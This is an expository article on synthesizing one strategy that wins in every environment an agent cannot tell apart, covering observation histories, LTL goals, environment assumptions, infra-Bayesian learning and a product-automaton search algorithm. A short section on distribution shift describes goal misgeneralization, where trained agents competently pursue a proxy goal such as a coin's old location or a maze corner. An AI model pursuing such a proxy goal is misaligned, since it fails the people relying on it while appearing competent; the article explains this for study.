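# Finding one strategy that works in every environment an agent cannot tell apart

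## What it means for one strategy to work in every environment

In computer science, synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a statement of what it must achieve. Reactive synthesis deals with programs that keep interacting with their environment instead of computing one result and halting, such as circuits, communication protocols and robot controllers. The aim is an algorithm that either produces a strategy, or rule of behaviour, that meets the goal whatever the environment does, or establishes that no such strategy exists. Often the designer does not know the environment exactly. There may be several candidates that look the same to the agent at the start, and the agent is not told which one it faces. The designer then needs one strategy that reaches the goal in all of them.

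### Agents, environments and observation histories

An agent is whatever carries out the strategy, such as a robot or a program. Its environment is everything it interacts with. At each moment the environment has a state, such as the positions of the robot and every obstacle, and it moves to a new state when the agent acts. After each step the agent receives an observation, which usually reveals only part of the state. Two different states can therefore produce the same observation, even in different environments.

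Hu and De Giacomo's *Generalized Planning* describes an agent using only the set of actions it can perform and the set of observations it can make. The observation history is the sequence of observations the agent has received so far. A strategy, which the paper calls a plan, is a function σ that takes an observation history and returns an action or the instruction to stop. The history need not include past actions, because anyone can work them out from the strategy and the observations. The definition doesn't refer to any environment, so the same strategy can run in environments that work in completely different ways, as long as they accept the same actions and return observations from the same set.

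Their example is a robot in a row of cells. It starts in cell A at one end, must reach cell B at the other, and can observe only whether it is at B. Four moves to the right reach B in a row of five cells but stop one cell short in a row of six. The strategy "Move right until you observe B" works in rows of every length, though the robot never learns how long its row is.

A strategy σ depends only on the observation history, so the agent must act the same way after the same history in every environment. If h = h′, then σ(h) = σ(h′), even if h and h′ arose in different environments. Game theorists often let a "history" include events that the player did not see, and then they have to add this rule as a separate condition. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) calls the condition uniformity and requires a strategy to give the same action after any two histories that the player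 cannot tell apart.

The agent must act the same way in two environments only until they produce different observations, after which it can treat them differently. In *Synthesizing Agent Protocols From LTL Specifications Against Multiple Partially-Observable Environments*, De Giacomo, Felli and Lomuscio (2012) call a set of environments indistinguishable when the agent cannot identify the one it is in "unless through observations".

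### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two closed doors that look alike and may open only one. In environment L a prize is behind the left door, and in environment R it is behind the right one. Each environment has a winning strategy, which is to open the left door in L and the right door in R. But no deterministic strategy wins in both, because the agent has the same observation history in L and R when it has to choose, and so it opens the same door in both.

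The two claims at issue differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

- For every environment E there is a strategy σ such that σ wins in E.
- There is a strategy σ such that, for every environment E, σ wins in E.

"For every environment E there is a strategy σ that wins" lets σ depend on E, as if someone had told the agent where it was. "There is a strategy σ that wins in every environment" is a stronger claim, because the designer must choose σ without knowing E. The stronger claim implies the weaker, but the doors example shows that the converse fails.

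Logicians who study knowledge have described the same gap. In *Constructive Knowledge*, a robber faces a safe whose code is 23087. The strategy "type 23087" opens it, and it trivially obeys the same-history rule because it ignores observations. The robber knows that a winning strategy exists, but he lacks the ability to open the safe because, for all he knows, the code could be any other number, and no single number opens every safe he might be facing. In the terms of *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014), he knows *de dicto* that there is a winning strategy but does not know *de re* which strategy wins. So a strategy must obey the rule and win in every environment the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one.

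The agent can also choose at random. If it opens the left door with probability p, it wins with probability p in L and 1 − p in R. Its worst-case value is the smaller of these two numbers, which is highest at p = ½. By flipping a fair coin, the agent wins half the time in each environment. This is better than the worst case of any fixed choice, which is zero, but well short of a guaranteed win. If someone could move the prize after seeing the coin land, the agent's chance of winning would fall back to zero.

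A designer who knows how often each environment occurs may prefer to maximize the average. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, compare this standard with the worst-case one for environments with random transitions. Under the universal standard, an adversary picks the environment after the designer has fixed the strategy. Under the prior standard, the environment is drawn at random from a known distribution. If L has probability b, the best average in the door problem is the larger of b and 1 − b. When b = 0.9, the agent does best by always opening the left door, which wins nine times in ten overall but never in R. Bordais and Raskin prove that the best worst-case value equals the lowest best average over all distributions. In the door problem, the best average is lowest at b = ½, where it is ½, the same as the coin's guarantee.

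They also prove that the standards agree when success must be perfect. If the distribution gives every environment positive probability, a strategy that wins with probability one on average also wins with probability one in each environment. A designer who insists on winning with probability one in every environment therefore does not need to know how likely each environment is.

Information changes the door problem much more than randomness does. If an arrow above the doors points to the prize, the agent first observes "arrow left" in L and "arrow right" in R, so the histories differ before it has to act. The strategy "open the door the arrow points to" then wins in both environments, and it is a single strategy even though it leads to different actions. But the arrow has to be right in every environment in the set. If a third environment has the arrow pointing left and the prize on the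 right, the agent again has no strategy that wins in every environment, because it sees "arrow left" both there and in L.

The agent can also gather information by acting. If the rules allowed it to open a second door, it could open the left one first, and seeing an empty room would give it the information it lacked. When observations give only probabilistic evidence, the result is weaker. Bordais and Raskin describe a card game in which one of two card types has twice as many copies in the deck as the other, and the player may ask for as many draws as he likes before guessing which type it is. Each draw shows the more common type with probability ⅔. Any finite sample may still contain more cards of the less common type, so no strategy wins with certainty, but the player can make the chance of error as small as he wants by drawing enough cards, whichever deck he has.

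### Goals that unfold over time

Finding the prize is a goal about one moment. Other goals concern a whole course of events, and the usual language for them is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Two of them go a long way. F p means that p holds now or at some later moment, and G p means that p holds now and at every later moment. The goal in the door problem is simply

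F prize.

De Giacomo and colleagues use a longer formula for a car that has to keep travelling between two places, A and B, on a grid that a train crosses:

G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G ¬dead.

G F A means that at every moment the car is either visiting A or will visit it later, so it visits A infinitely often. The next part requires the same for B, and the last part requires that the car never collide. A single crash violates this goal, but no finite stretch of driving can show that the car has met it.

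LTL describes infinite runs. A variant called LTLf uses the same operators for finite runs, which can change what a formula means. On a finite run, G F A means that the car is at A in the final step, because no later visit is possible. With finite runs the strategy must also decide when to stop, and the order of the quantifiers matters again. Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* that their definition does not allow a separate stopping time for each sequence of unseen events. The controller must choose when to stop from what it can observe, and the goal must hold at that time for every unseen sequence. It therefore cannot use the rule "stop as soon as the job is done" if it cannot see whether the job is done.

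### From Church's circuits to sets of environments

The problem predates temporal logic. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, traces it to 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of building a circuit from a logical specification. The circuit must respond to each input in an endless stream with an output, so that the inputs and outputs together satisfy the specification for every possible input stream. The input stream corresponds to the unknown environment. In 1969 Büchi and Landweber solved the problem by treating it as a game between the circuit and its environment, in which a correct circuit is a winning strategy against the environment.

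When researchers took up the problem for temporal logic around 1981, some used a weaker requirement. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recounts that Wolper and Emerson regarded a specification as realizable whenever it was satisfiable, meaning that at least one course of events fulfils it. He objects that the resulting programs work only if the environment cooperates fully. His counterexample is a specification that ties the system's present output to a future input. For every future there is a correct output now, but the system would need what Pnueli calls "clairvoyance" to choose it, because it cannot know the future, just as the agent in the two-door problem cannot know where the prize is.

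For temporal-logic goals, Pnueli and Rosner (1989) took the stricter view in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* that a program realizes a specification only if every run it can produce satisfies the specification, including runs against a hostile environment. By Pnueli's account, the computing time this can require discouraged research for a long time.

Their problem still let the specification refer only to signals that the program could read. *Synthesis with Incomplete Information* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1997) also allows specifications that refer to signals it cannot read. In one example, a scheduler controls a printer that two users share. It sees when a user sends a paper but not whether the paper contains a bug, and under a new regulation it must never print a buggy paper from the first user. Two input sequences that differ only in the bugs look identical to the scheduler, so it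 must respond identically to both. It could comply by never printing anything for that user. But if it must also eventually print every bug-free paper, no scheduler can succeed, because it would have to print the first user's bug-free papers and withhold buggy ones that look identical to it.

In 2011 Hu and De Giacomo defined the problem directly in terms of a set of environments, which can have unrelated states and even separate goals. A solution is one plan that succeeds in every environment in the set. Older planning problems in which the agent knows the rules of its world but not its starting state become a special case, with one environment for each possible start. De Giacomo and colleagues then extended the approach from goals of reaching some state to arbitrary LTL goals. Later research on what the agent cannot see includes *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory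 Abstractions* (2026), which treats systems with infinitely many states and actions by computing what a strategy should remember separately from the strategy itself.

### Distribution shift and goal misgeneralization

In machine learning, an agent usually learns its strategy through training, and the learned strategy is called a "policy". Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent that behaved well in training competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin and, after researchers moved the coin, went to the coin's old location.

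A strategy that is guaranteed to work in every environment in a set will still work if the proportions of those environments change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) models distribution shift as this kind of change, with the set itself staying fixed. A policy that always wins in environments making up 99 per cent of training and always fails in the rest averages 0.99 in training, but only 0.01 if the proportions are reversed in use. A strategy that wins in every environment in the set averages 1 whatever the proportions. The guarantee does not cover environments outside the set.

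Goal misgeneralization requires a proxy goal that rewards nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" does almost as well as "go to the cheese". Going to the corner is not a winning strategy if the set contains even one maze where the mouse would miss the cheese by doing so, however rarely that maze occurs in training. This protection also depends on the formula stating the intended goal, because a designer who wrote "reach the corner" would get a strategy for reaching corners.

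The mouse has a winning strategy because it can see the cheese, but training can settle on a different one. No amount of training would help the agent at the two doors, because it has no winning strategy to learn.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study goal misgeneralization with a definition of "agent" that uses the weaker order of the quantifiers. Their agent is a map from distribution shifts to policies, and it counts as robustly capable if it maps each shift to a policy that is optimal for that shift. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from station reports. It learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind", so it ignores that reading and infers the wind from the other measurements. If it did not know about the jam, a report from a calm day with a working gauge could be identical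 to one from a windy day with the jammed gauge, and it would have to give the same answer to both.

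## Describing the environments, the observations and the goal

Before an algorithm can look for a winning strategy, a designer must specify which environments the agent might face, what it can observe and what it must achieve. Choosing the set of environments requires most of the judgement. A strategy that wins in every environment in a set also wins in any subset, so adding environments can only remove winning strategies, and leaving some out can only weaken the guarantee. The designer can list the environments one by one, state an assumption about how they behave, use variables that the agent cannot see, or use sets of probability distributions.

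### A finite list

De Giacomo and colleagues model each environment on a list as a machine with finitely many states, a starting state and a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the agent's action. The same list can include a grid with a moving train and a cave with a monster in it, as long as the machines share the agent's actions and a common set of signals.

A list suits a designer who can name the cases, such as a dozen floor plans. It keeps every detail of each case, which the agent can use to rule cases out as it goes. It omits any case the designer did not think of. Each machine is deterministic, so if a person is walking through the building, the list needs a separate entry for every way that person might behave. A finite list also cannot include rows of cells of every possible length.

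### An assumption about how the environment behaves

A designer who knows a regularity but not the mechanism behind it can state the regularity in temporal logic. For example, G(call → F lift) means that whenever the robot calls the lift, the lift eventually comes. One formula like this covers infinitely many environments but does not indicate how likely any of them is.

The usual method takes an assumption α and a goal γ and looks for a strategy that makes "if α then γ" true on every run. This treats the assumption as the set of runs, or traces, that satisfy α. *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) discusses two problems with this method. The better known one is that "if α then γ" is also true when α is false. For example, if the goal is to drive from one city to another and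 the assumption is that the car does not crash, a strategy that drives the car into a wall satisfies the implication.

Researchers usually rule this out by requiring that some environment can guarantee α whatever the agent does, but the other problem remains. An environment has no access to the future, so its response at any moment can depend only on the interaction so far. In that sense it also follows a strategy, which here means a function from histories to responses and implies no intention. Aminof and colleagues therefore define an assumption as a non-empty set of environment strategies. For a formula α, the set consists of the strategies that guarantee α against every agent.

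Some runs satisfy α although no environment that guarantees α can produce them. Take the assumption "if the agent ever presses the button, the light is on at every step". A run with no press and no light satisfies it. But an environment that guarantees it must keep the light on from the start, because the agent might press the button later. The paper uses "the core of α" for the set of runs that environments guaranteeing α can produce. In this example, the core is "the light is always on". A satisfiable formula is "proper" if its core contains every run that satisfies it.

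When the agent observes everything and some environment can guarantee α, the two views agree on whether a winning strategy exists. They can disagree when the environment's moves are hidden, as in this restatement of one of the paper's examples. The environment puts a coin under a cup, and then the agent names a side without looking. The goal is to name the correct side. The assumption is "the coin shows heads, or the agent names the wrong side".

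If the assumption is a set of runs, the agent has no winning strategy. Whichever side it names, there is a run where the coin shows the other side. That run satisfies the assumption, because the agent is wrong, but fails the goal. The agent does have a winning strategy if we consider only environments that guarantee the assumption. The coin goes down before the agent speaks, so an environment that lays tails cannot prevent the agent from saying "tails", which would break the assumption. The remaining environments all lay heads, so the agent wins by saying "heads".

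This assumption is contrived, but a designer can produce an improper one by joining two proper ones. For example, an environment can guarantee a signal at every step until the agent first lets go of a lever, and no signal from then on. An environment can also guarantee that no signal ever comes. No environment can guarantee both, because the agent may hold the lever at the first step. Designers usually build long specifications by joining assumptions, so the result seems worth checking. Aminof and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether an LTL formula is proper and another that computes its core. They also prove that the core of an LTL formula can itself be written in LTL, so a designer can substitute it for the original. Some assumptions are always proper and need no check, including the rules of a planning problem in which an action has several possible effects and any satisfiable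 formula that mentions only variables the environment controls.

### Hidden variables that may take any value

*LTLf and LDLf Synthesis Under Partial Observability* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2016) divides a task's variables into those the agent sets and those the environment sets. The agent observes only some of the environment's variables, and the goal must hold for every sequence of values the hidden ones might take.

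Hidden yes-or-no variables describe the environments very compactly. Ten of them have 1,024 combinations, and the combination can change at every step. This description suits faults, other people's moves and anything else that may change during the task.

The set that the formula describes can easily be larger than the designer meant, because a hidden variable can take any value at any time unless the formula restricts it. Suppose the agent at the two doors may open both, one after the other, and a hidden variable records where the prize is. If that variable can change freely, the prize may be behind the right door when the agent opens the left one, and behind the left door when it opens the right one, so no strategy is sure to find it. The designer has to add the assumption that the prize stays where it is. Opening both doors then works. This assumption is proper because it mentions only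 the environment's own variable.

Hiding a variable may make the goal take longer to reach without making it unreachable. Alon and colleagues describe a controller that reads an input i and sets an output o. If a second input u is true at the last step, o must have equalled i at some step. If u is false at the last step, at least one of i and o must have been true at some step. A controller that can read u finishes in one step. Without u, it has to satisfy both conditions, and if i starts out false this takes two steps, with o false in the first and true in the second.

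### Sets of probability distributions

When a list, a formula or hidden variables describe the set of environments, the guarantee holds only if the true environment belongs to the set. If an agent learns in the open world, a set of exact descriptions is unlikely to contain its true environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the real world would need an astronomical number of states, and that the world is far more complex computationally than any agent in it. Other agents add to the problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that if Alice and Bob each learn the other's strategy from a class of candidates, the strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, in which case Alice's strategy is not among the candidates Bob considers.

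A learner can keep making the same mistake forever if the true environment is not on its list. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a learner that assumes a sequence of coin flips comes from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long block, the learner gives a probability of about ⅔ to the side that has just come up, but the next block consists entirely of the other side.

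Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision that Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy developed for this problem. They presented it in 2020, under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. A hypothesis in this theory can describe only part of the environment. Their example is "every other bit is a 0", which specifies only half of a sequence. Such a hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions that fit it. The agent chooses the policy whose worst expected result over that set is best.

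In Appel and Kosoy's version a model M assigns to each action a a set M(a) of distributions over what the agent may observe next. The set is convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members. If r(a, o) is the reward for taking action a and observing o, the value of the action is

f(a) = min E[r(a, o)], over all distributions in M(a).

Someone who knew M would take the action with the largest f(a). The paper's example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move, but the robot has only a set of possible distributions for how the people in the house behave. The actual distribution can be a different member of the set in every round and can depend on what the robot did before.

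The agent does not know M at the start. It has a class of candidate models and must learn to act well under the true one while guarding against every possibility that model allows. Appel and Kosoy measure its success by regret, which they define as the shortfall from what someone who knew M, but not which distributions would occur, could guarantee. They avoid the usual comparison with the best action in hindsight because, in some environments of this kind, that shortfall must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Several candidate models can be true at once, and an agent with low regret under all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees.

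*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change every round. The agent always plays the second machine because its guaranteed value is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. A Bayesian agent must first choose a prior distribution over the possible probabilities. With a uniform prior it would also play the second machine, as the paper acknowledges, so the example shows a difference in what the agents must assume more than in how well they do.

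The results differ more clearly when the environment contains a good predictor. In a thought experiment that Gelb describes, Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and picks one to ask. Bob may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who sees even odds on each question, so he expects to gain five cents and accepts. But Omega can predict Bob's answers and knows a lot about the correct ones. Bob gets at least one of the two questions wrong three times in four, and if Omega always asks a question he gets wrong when there is one, he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent includes distributions in which the choice of question depends on the answers. Every bet then has a negative worst-case value, so the agent declines. According to Gelb, Bob can avoid these losses only by giving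 up the assumption that his bet doesn't affect the true answer.

Sets of distributions are not quite enough once the agent has to revise its beliefs partway through. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent sees how a fair coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns ½ if the coin shows tails, whatever it says, but if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads". The best plan is to always say "tails", which guarantees an average of ½, while naming the side that shows guarantees only ¼.

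Now suppose the coin shows heads. If the agent considers only the reward it can still get, both answers have a worst case of 0, and it has no reason to keep to its plan. To fix this, the agent stores a second number with each distribution, the expected reward from the branch that did not happen. This number is ½ in the first environment and ¼ in the second. When the agent adds these numbers back, the worst case is again ½ for "tails" and ¼ for "heads".

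The infra-Bayesian description suits an agent that has to learn in a world too complex to model, and whose designer can express success as an average reward. Its guarantee concerns expected results, so a single run can still go badly. The guarantee also requires at least one hypothesis to be true, though a partial description is much easier to get right than a complete one. Efficient learners are hard to find. Kosoy and Pathak give one that runs in polynomial time when each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the agent's choice to the average outcome, and they show that several slight generalizations are NP-hard. Their learner need not identify the true equations completely. If the outcomes never vary in some way that the equations allow, the learner never discovers that they could, and it does no worse as a result.

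### What the agent senses, and inputs that may be wrong

The second part of the description is the observation function, which De Giacomo and colleagues split in two. A function perc gives the signal that each environment state emits, and a function obs gives what the agent registers when that signal arrives. When the environment is in state e, the agent therefore observes obs(perc(e)). A designer can describe the environments once and try different sensors by changing only obs. To model an agent that cannot detect a certain signal, the designer maps that signal to the same observation as "nothing to report". Merging signals this way makes more histories look identical to the agent. This can remove winning strategies but never add any, because an agent with sharper sensors can always ignore the extra detail.

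An input may also be wrong. A designer can treat it as hidden, which is safe but throws away information that is right most of the time. Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input*, let the strategy use such an input while limiting the damage if it is false. The designer divides the inputs into reliable and unreliable ones and writes two goals, a main goal and a backup goal. For every sequence of readings, the strategy must reach a moment at which two conditions hold:

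- The run, taken exactly as the agent read it, satisfies the main goal.
- Every run with the same actions and the same reliable inputs, but any values at all for the unreliable ones, satisfies the backup goal.

One example is a robot that crosses a network of paths on which traps can divert it. The same strategy must bring the robot to one of a few secure places if it senses the traps correctly, and to somewhere in a larger safe region if it does not. A robot that ignored its trap sensor might reach only the larger region even when the sensor worked.

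The backup goal can also change which strategies are acceptable. A hiker wants to eat every harmless berry along a trail, but her sense of which ones are poisonous is unreliable. Her backup goal is to avoid being sick at the end. Eating only the berries that look harmless achieves the main goal but can leave her sick. If a medicinal herb grows somewhere on the trail, she can eat every berry, pick the herb and take it after the last berry. Without the herb, she generally has no strategy that meets both goals.

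The problem becomes ordinary synthesis with trusted inputs if the backup goal is trivially true, and synthesis with hidden inputs if the main goal is trivially true. Once any reading is false, only the backup goal is guaranteed, regardless of how many other readings are false. Designers can similarly pair one goal for the environment's expected behaviour with another for its exceptional behaviour.

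### One goal or several, seen or unseen

De Giacomo and colleagues normally write the goal as one formula about the signals that all the environments share. Such a formula cannot distinguish two states that emit the same signal. When success differs between environments, they give each environment its own goal, stated in terms of its own states. At the two doors, the goal would be "be in the left room" in L and "be in the right room" in R, without a common signal such as "prize". The same strategy must still achieve the respective goal in every environment, and their algorithm needs only minor changes to handle this.

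A goal can refer to signals that the agent's sensors miss, so the agent may achieve it without being able to tell. In one example, the agent must visit two places again and again but cannot detect when it reaches one of them. This is not a problem, because the agent never has to stop.

A task with an end is harder, because the agent may stop only when it can be sure that the goal holds. It can sometimes be sure without sensing the goal. Suppose the robot in the row of cells cannot detect cell B, but the row has at most six cells and a move against the end wall leaves the robot where it is. Five moves to the right bring it to B in every such row, so it can then stop. If the row may have any length, no fixed number of moves guarantees that the robot has reached B.

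### How large to make the set

In the extreme case, a set that is too small is empty, which happens when no environment can guarantee the designer's assumption. Every strategy then wins in all environments in the set, because there are none, and an algorithm may return a worthless strategy. Aminof and colleagues therefore require the set to be non-empty. A more common mistake is to leave out the environment that the agent will actually face. In the two-door example, a designer who lists only L gets the strategy "open the left door" and a correct proof that it always wins in L. If the prize is actually on the right, the error cannot be detected from the proof, because the algorithm works only from the list.

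*Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) gives an example of a set of environments that is too large. A robot and a human take turns moving around a workspace with three charging stations. The robot must keep out of the human's way, and to recharge it has to stay at a station for two steps in a row. If the set contains every possible human behaviour, the robot has no winning strategy, because the human can always move into its lane. But an engineer could easily write a controller that works with any human who has something to do other than block the robot.

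Raju and colleagues shrink the set by modelling the human as a machine with a fixed number of states, which limits its memory. With three states, the human can block at most two of the three stations, and the robot can move around to find out which one stays free. With four states, the human can block all three. The limit also makes observation useful, because a human with three states has to repeat itself. With unlimited memory, it could behave one way for a thousand steps and differently afterwards, so its past behaviour would rule nothing out for the future.

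When the goal is a high average reward, including too many environments in the set lowers the reward but leaves the problem solvable. Aryal and colleagues measured this with two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, without telling the agent which is which. In a "risky" world, the better machine occasionally costs the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worst. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, it suffered a catastrophe in 4 per cent of runs. A Bayesian agent that started out believing only 1 per cent were risky suffered one in 65 per cent of runs. A Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with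 the correct probability.

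## Computing a strategy for a finite list of deterministic environments

A finite list of deterministic environments is the simplest of these descriptions to compute with. De Giacomo and colleagues give an algorithm that either returns a winning strategy for such a list or shows that none exists. The algorithm runs all the environments in parallel and picks an action for each at every step. It must pick the same action in environments that the agent could not tell apart at that step.

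### Action vectors and the indistinguishability relation

Suppose the list has k environments. At each step the algorithm picks a vector of k actions, ⟨a₁, …, aₖ⟩, where aᵢ is what the agent does in environment i. Without further constraints, the algorithm would just solve k separate planning problems. In the two-door example it would produce "left in L, right in R", which shows only that each environment has its own winning strategy.

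To get a single strategy, the algorithm also keeps a relation ≡ between environments. The statement i ≡ j means that the agent has had the same observation history in i and j so far. The relation obeys three rules:

- At the start, i ≡ j if the agent's first observation is the same in i and j.
- At every step, if i ≡ j, then aᵢ = aⱼ.
- After the step, i ≡ j still holds only if it held before and the new observations are the same.

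In the two-door example, L ≡ R holds at the start, so the only available vectors are ⟨left, left⟩ and ⟨right, right⟩, and each misses the prize in one environment. If an arrow points to the prize, the first observations differ and ⟨left, right⟩ becomes available. If the arrow lights up only when the agent presses a switch, the algorithm can first pick ⟨press, press⟩. L ≡ R then no longer holds, so the algorithm can pick ⟨left, right⟩. It needs no separate exploration phase, because the search will find an informative action whenever the goal depends on it.

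The idea of combining action vectors with such a relation comes from *Automata-Theoretic Approach to Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2000), which uses it for a single environment whose starting state the agent does not know, with one component for each possible starting state. *Agent Behavior Synthesis from Components* (Felli, 2013) notes that the version for many environments looks almost the same but solves a different problem. In that version, the components follow separate systems, which may have unrelated states and separate goals.

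### Checking an infinite run with a finite machine

A goal such as "visit A and B again and again and never crash" concerns an infinite run, so the algorithm needs a finite way to check it. It uses a Büchi automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite sequence of signals one at a time. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying the formula.

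Three states are enough for the goal about A and B. The automaton starts in "waiting for A" and moves to "waiting for B" when it reads the signal for A. When it reads the signal for B, it moves to the accepting state, "round complete", and then starts the next round. If it reads "dead", it has no next state and rejects the sequence. The automaton completes infinitely many rounds exactly when the agent visits both places infinitely often and never crashes.

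Other goals need a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible moves at the same step. For "from some point on, q holds forever", the automaton waits in its starting state and may switch at any moment to an accepting state, where it can stay only as long as q holds. It accepts the sequence if at least one switching time lets it stay there forever. Such choices cause trouble against a hostile environment, because q could fail after the automaton has switched, so general reactive synthesis needs a computationally intensive conversion to remove them. They are harmless here because a deterministic environment has only one possible future once the search has chosen the agent's actions, and the search can make each choice to fit that future.

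### Searching for a path and a loop

The algorithm combines all of this into one large machine, the product automaton. A state of the product records, for each environment, its current state, the agent's internal state there, and the state of a goal automaton reading its signals. It also records the relation ≡. A vector of actions leads from one product state to the next if it obeys the equal-action rule, each action is possible in its environment, and the agent's operating rules permit it.

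Each of the k goal automata must pass through an accepting state infinitely often, though not necessarily at the same time. A counter tracks this by pointing to environment 1 until the goal automaton there reaches an accepting state, then to environment 2, and so on, returning to 1 after k. If the counter goes round infinitely often, the agent meets the goal in every environment. Adding the counter turns the k conditions into one, and the product becomes an ordinary Büchi automaton.

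The product has finitely many states, so an infinite run that passes through accepting states infinitely often must visit at least one of them infinitely often. Conversely, a path from the start to an accepting state, followed by a cycle back to that state, gives an infinite run that meets the goal. The algorithm therefore only has to look for such a path and cycle, which together form a lasso. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that this takes time proportional to the size of the graph, although the graph grows exponentially with the number of environments.

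Ordinary planning software, which normally looks for a finite sequence of actions that leads to a goal state, can also find lassos. In *Computing Infinite Plans for LTL Goals Using a Classical Planner*, Patrizi and colleagues added an artificial action that marks the current state as the start of a loop, and made returning to that state part of the goal. In one of their tests, a robotic creature on a grid had to eat, drink and sleep in time and keep returning to its partner. The planner found an endless routine in 31 seconds on a three-by-three grid and in about 16 minutes on a five-by-five grid, but ran out of memory on a six-by-six grid. This test used a single known environment. De Giacomo and colleagues left implementing their method for several environments to later research.

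### Why the algorithm's answer is correct

If the search finds a run, it gives us a strategy. For each observation history that occurs in the run, the relation links all the environments that have produced that history, so the run assigns them the same action, and the strategy returns that action. Because environment i is deterministic, it goes through exactly the states listed in component i of the run when the agent follows the strategy. The goal automaton for i accepts the resulting signals, so the agent meets the goal there. This argument requires each environment to have a single future. When hidden inputs can change during the task, an algorithm has to track sets of possible states instead.

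Conversely, suppose that some strategy σ wins in all k environments. Running σ in each of them produces a sequence of action vectors. These vectors obey the equal-action rule because σ returns the same action after the same history. Each goal automaton can accept its sequence of signals because σ meets the goal in every environment. The vectors therefore trace out an accepting run of the product, so the search must find an accepting run, though perhaps not this one. This means that a failed search proves that no winning strategy exists.

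If the search finds no winning strategy, then no randomized strategy can win with probability one in each of the k environments either. If one did, almost every sequence of coin flips would win in all k at once, and fixing one such sequence in advance would give a deterministic winning strategy, which the search has ruled out.

### A tree whose branches end in loops

A pair of environments that leaves the relation ≡ never returns, because once the agent's histories in i and j differ, all later histories contain that difference. At any time, the relation sorts the k environments into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. Each split adds at least one group, and there are never more than k groups, so a strategy contains at most k − 1 splits, counting any that the agent's first observation causes.

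All the splits happen before the loop. The cycle that the search finds returns to the same product state, which includes the relation, so no pair can have dropped out of the relation along the way. The strategy is thus a decision tree in which the agent's observations determine which branch it takes, and every branch ends in a loop. On the loop, observations no longer help the agent work out which environment it is in, and it could carry out the same actions without them. The agent may never find out which environment it is in. If two environments keep producing the same observations, they share a branch, and the loop at its end meets the goal in both.

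An agent that follows the tree needs to remember only which node it has reached, rather than the whole observation history, which grows without limit. The tree has at most k nodes for each step of the lasso, so the agent needs only finite memory. Even if a working strategy uses unlimited memory and never repeats itself, its run through the product must return to some accepting state, and the agent could then repeat forever what it did between the two visits.

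Some memory is often necessary. Felli gives the example of a robot that must walk along a corridor to B and then return to A. The blank cells in between look the same in both directions, so a robot without memory would always move the same way when it saw one. One bit recording whether the robot has already been to B is enough, and the same two-state controller solves many variations of the problem. The solver in Hu and De Giacomo's *A Generic Technique for Synthesizing Bounded Finite-State Controllers* searches directly for a controller of limited size and finds one whenever one exists.

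### Two railway grids and a cave

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the method with three environments. Grid 1 has two rows of four cells. A car starts at A in the top left corner, B is in the bottom right corner, and a train shuttles between the two cells of the third column. Grid 2 is the same size, but A and B are at the two ends of the bottom row and the train follows a bent track. The third environment is a version of a textbook puzzle called the Wumpus world, set in a cave with three rows of four cells. A hero starts at A in the top left corner, and the gold is at B in the bottom right corner. One of the other cells contains a pit, and another contains a monster called the Wumpus.

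All three environments use the same five signals: "at A", "at B", "danger", "dead" and "nothing". In the cave, "danger" marks a cell next to the pit or the Wumpus. In Grid 1, it means the car is on one track cell and the train is on the other. The agent cannot detect "at B" and observes "nothing" there. It can move in four directions or wait, but its operating rules forbid waiting when it observes "danger". The goal is to visit A and B again and again and never die.

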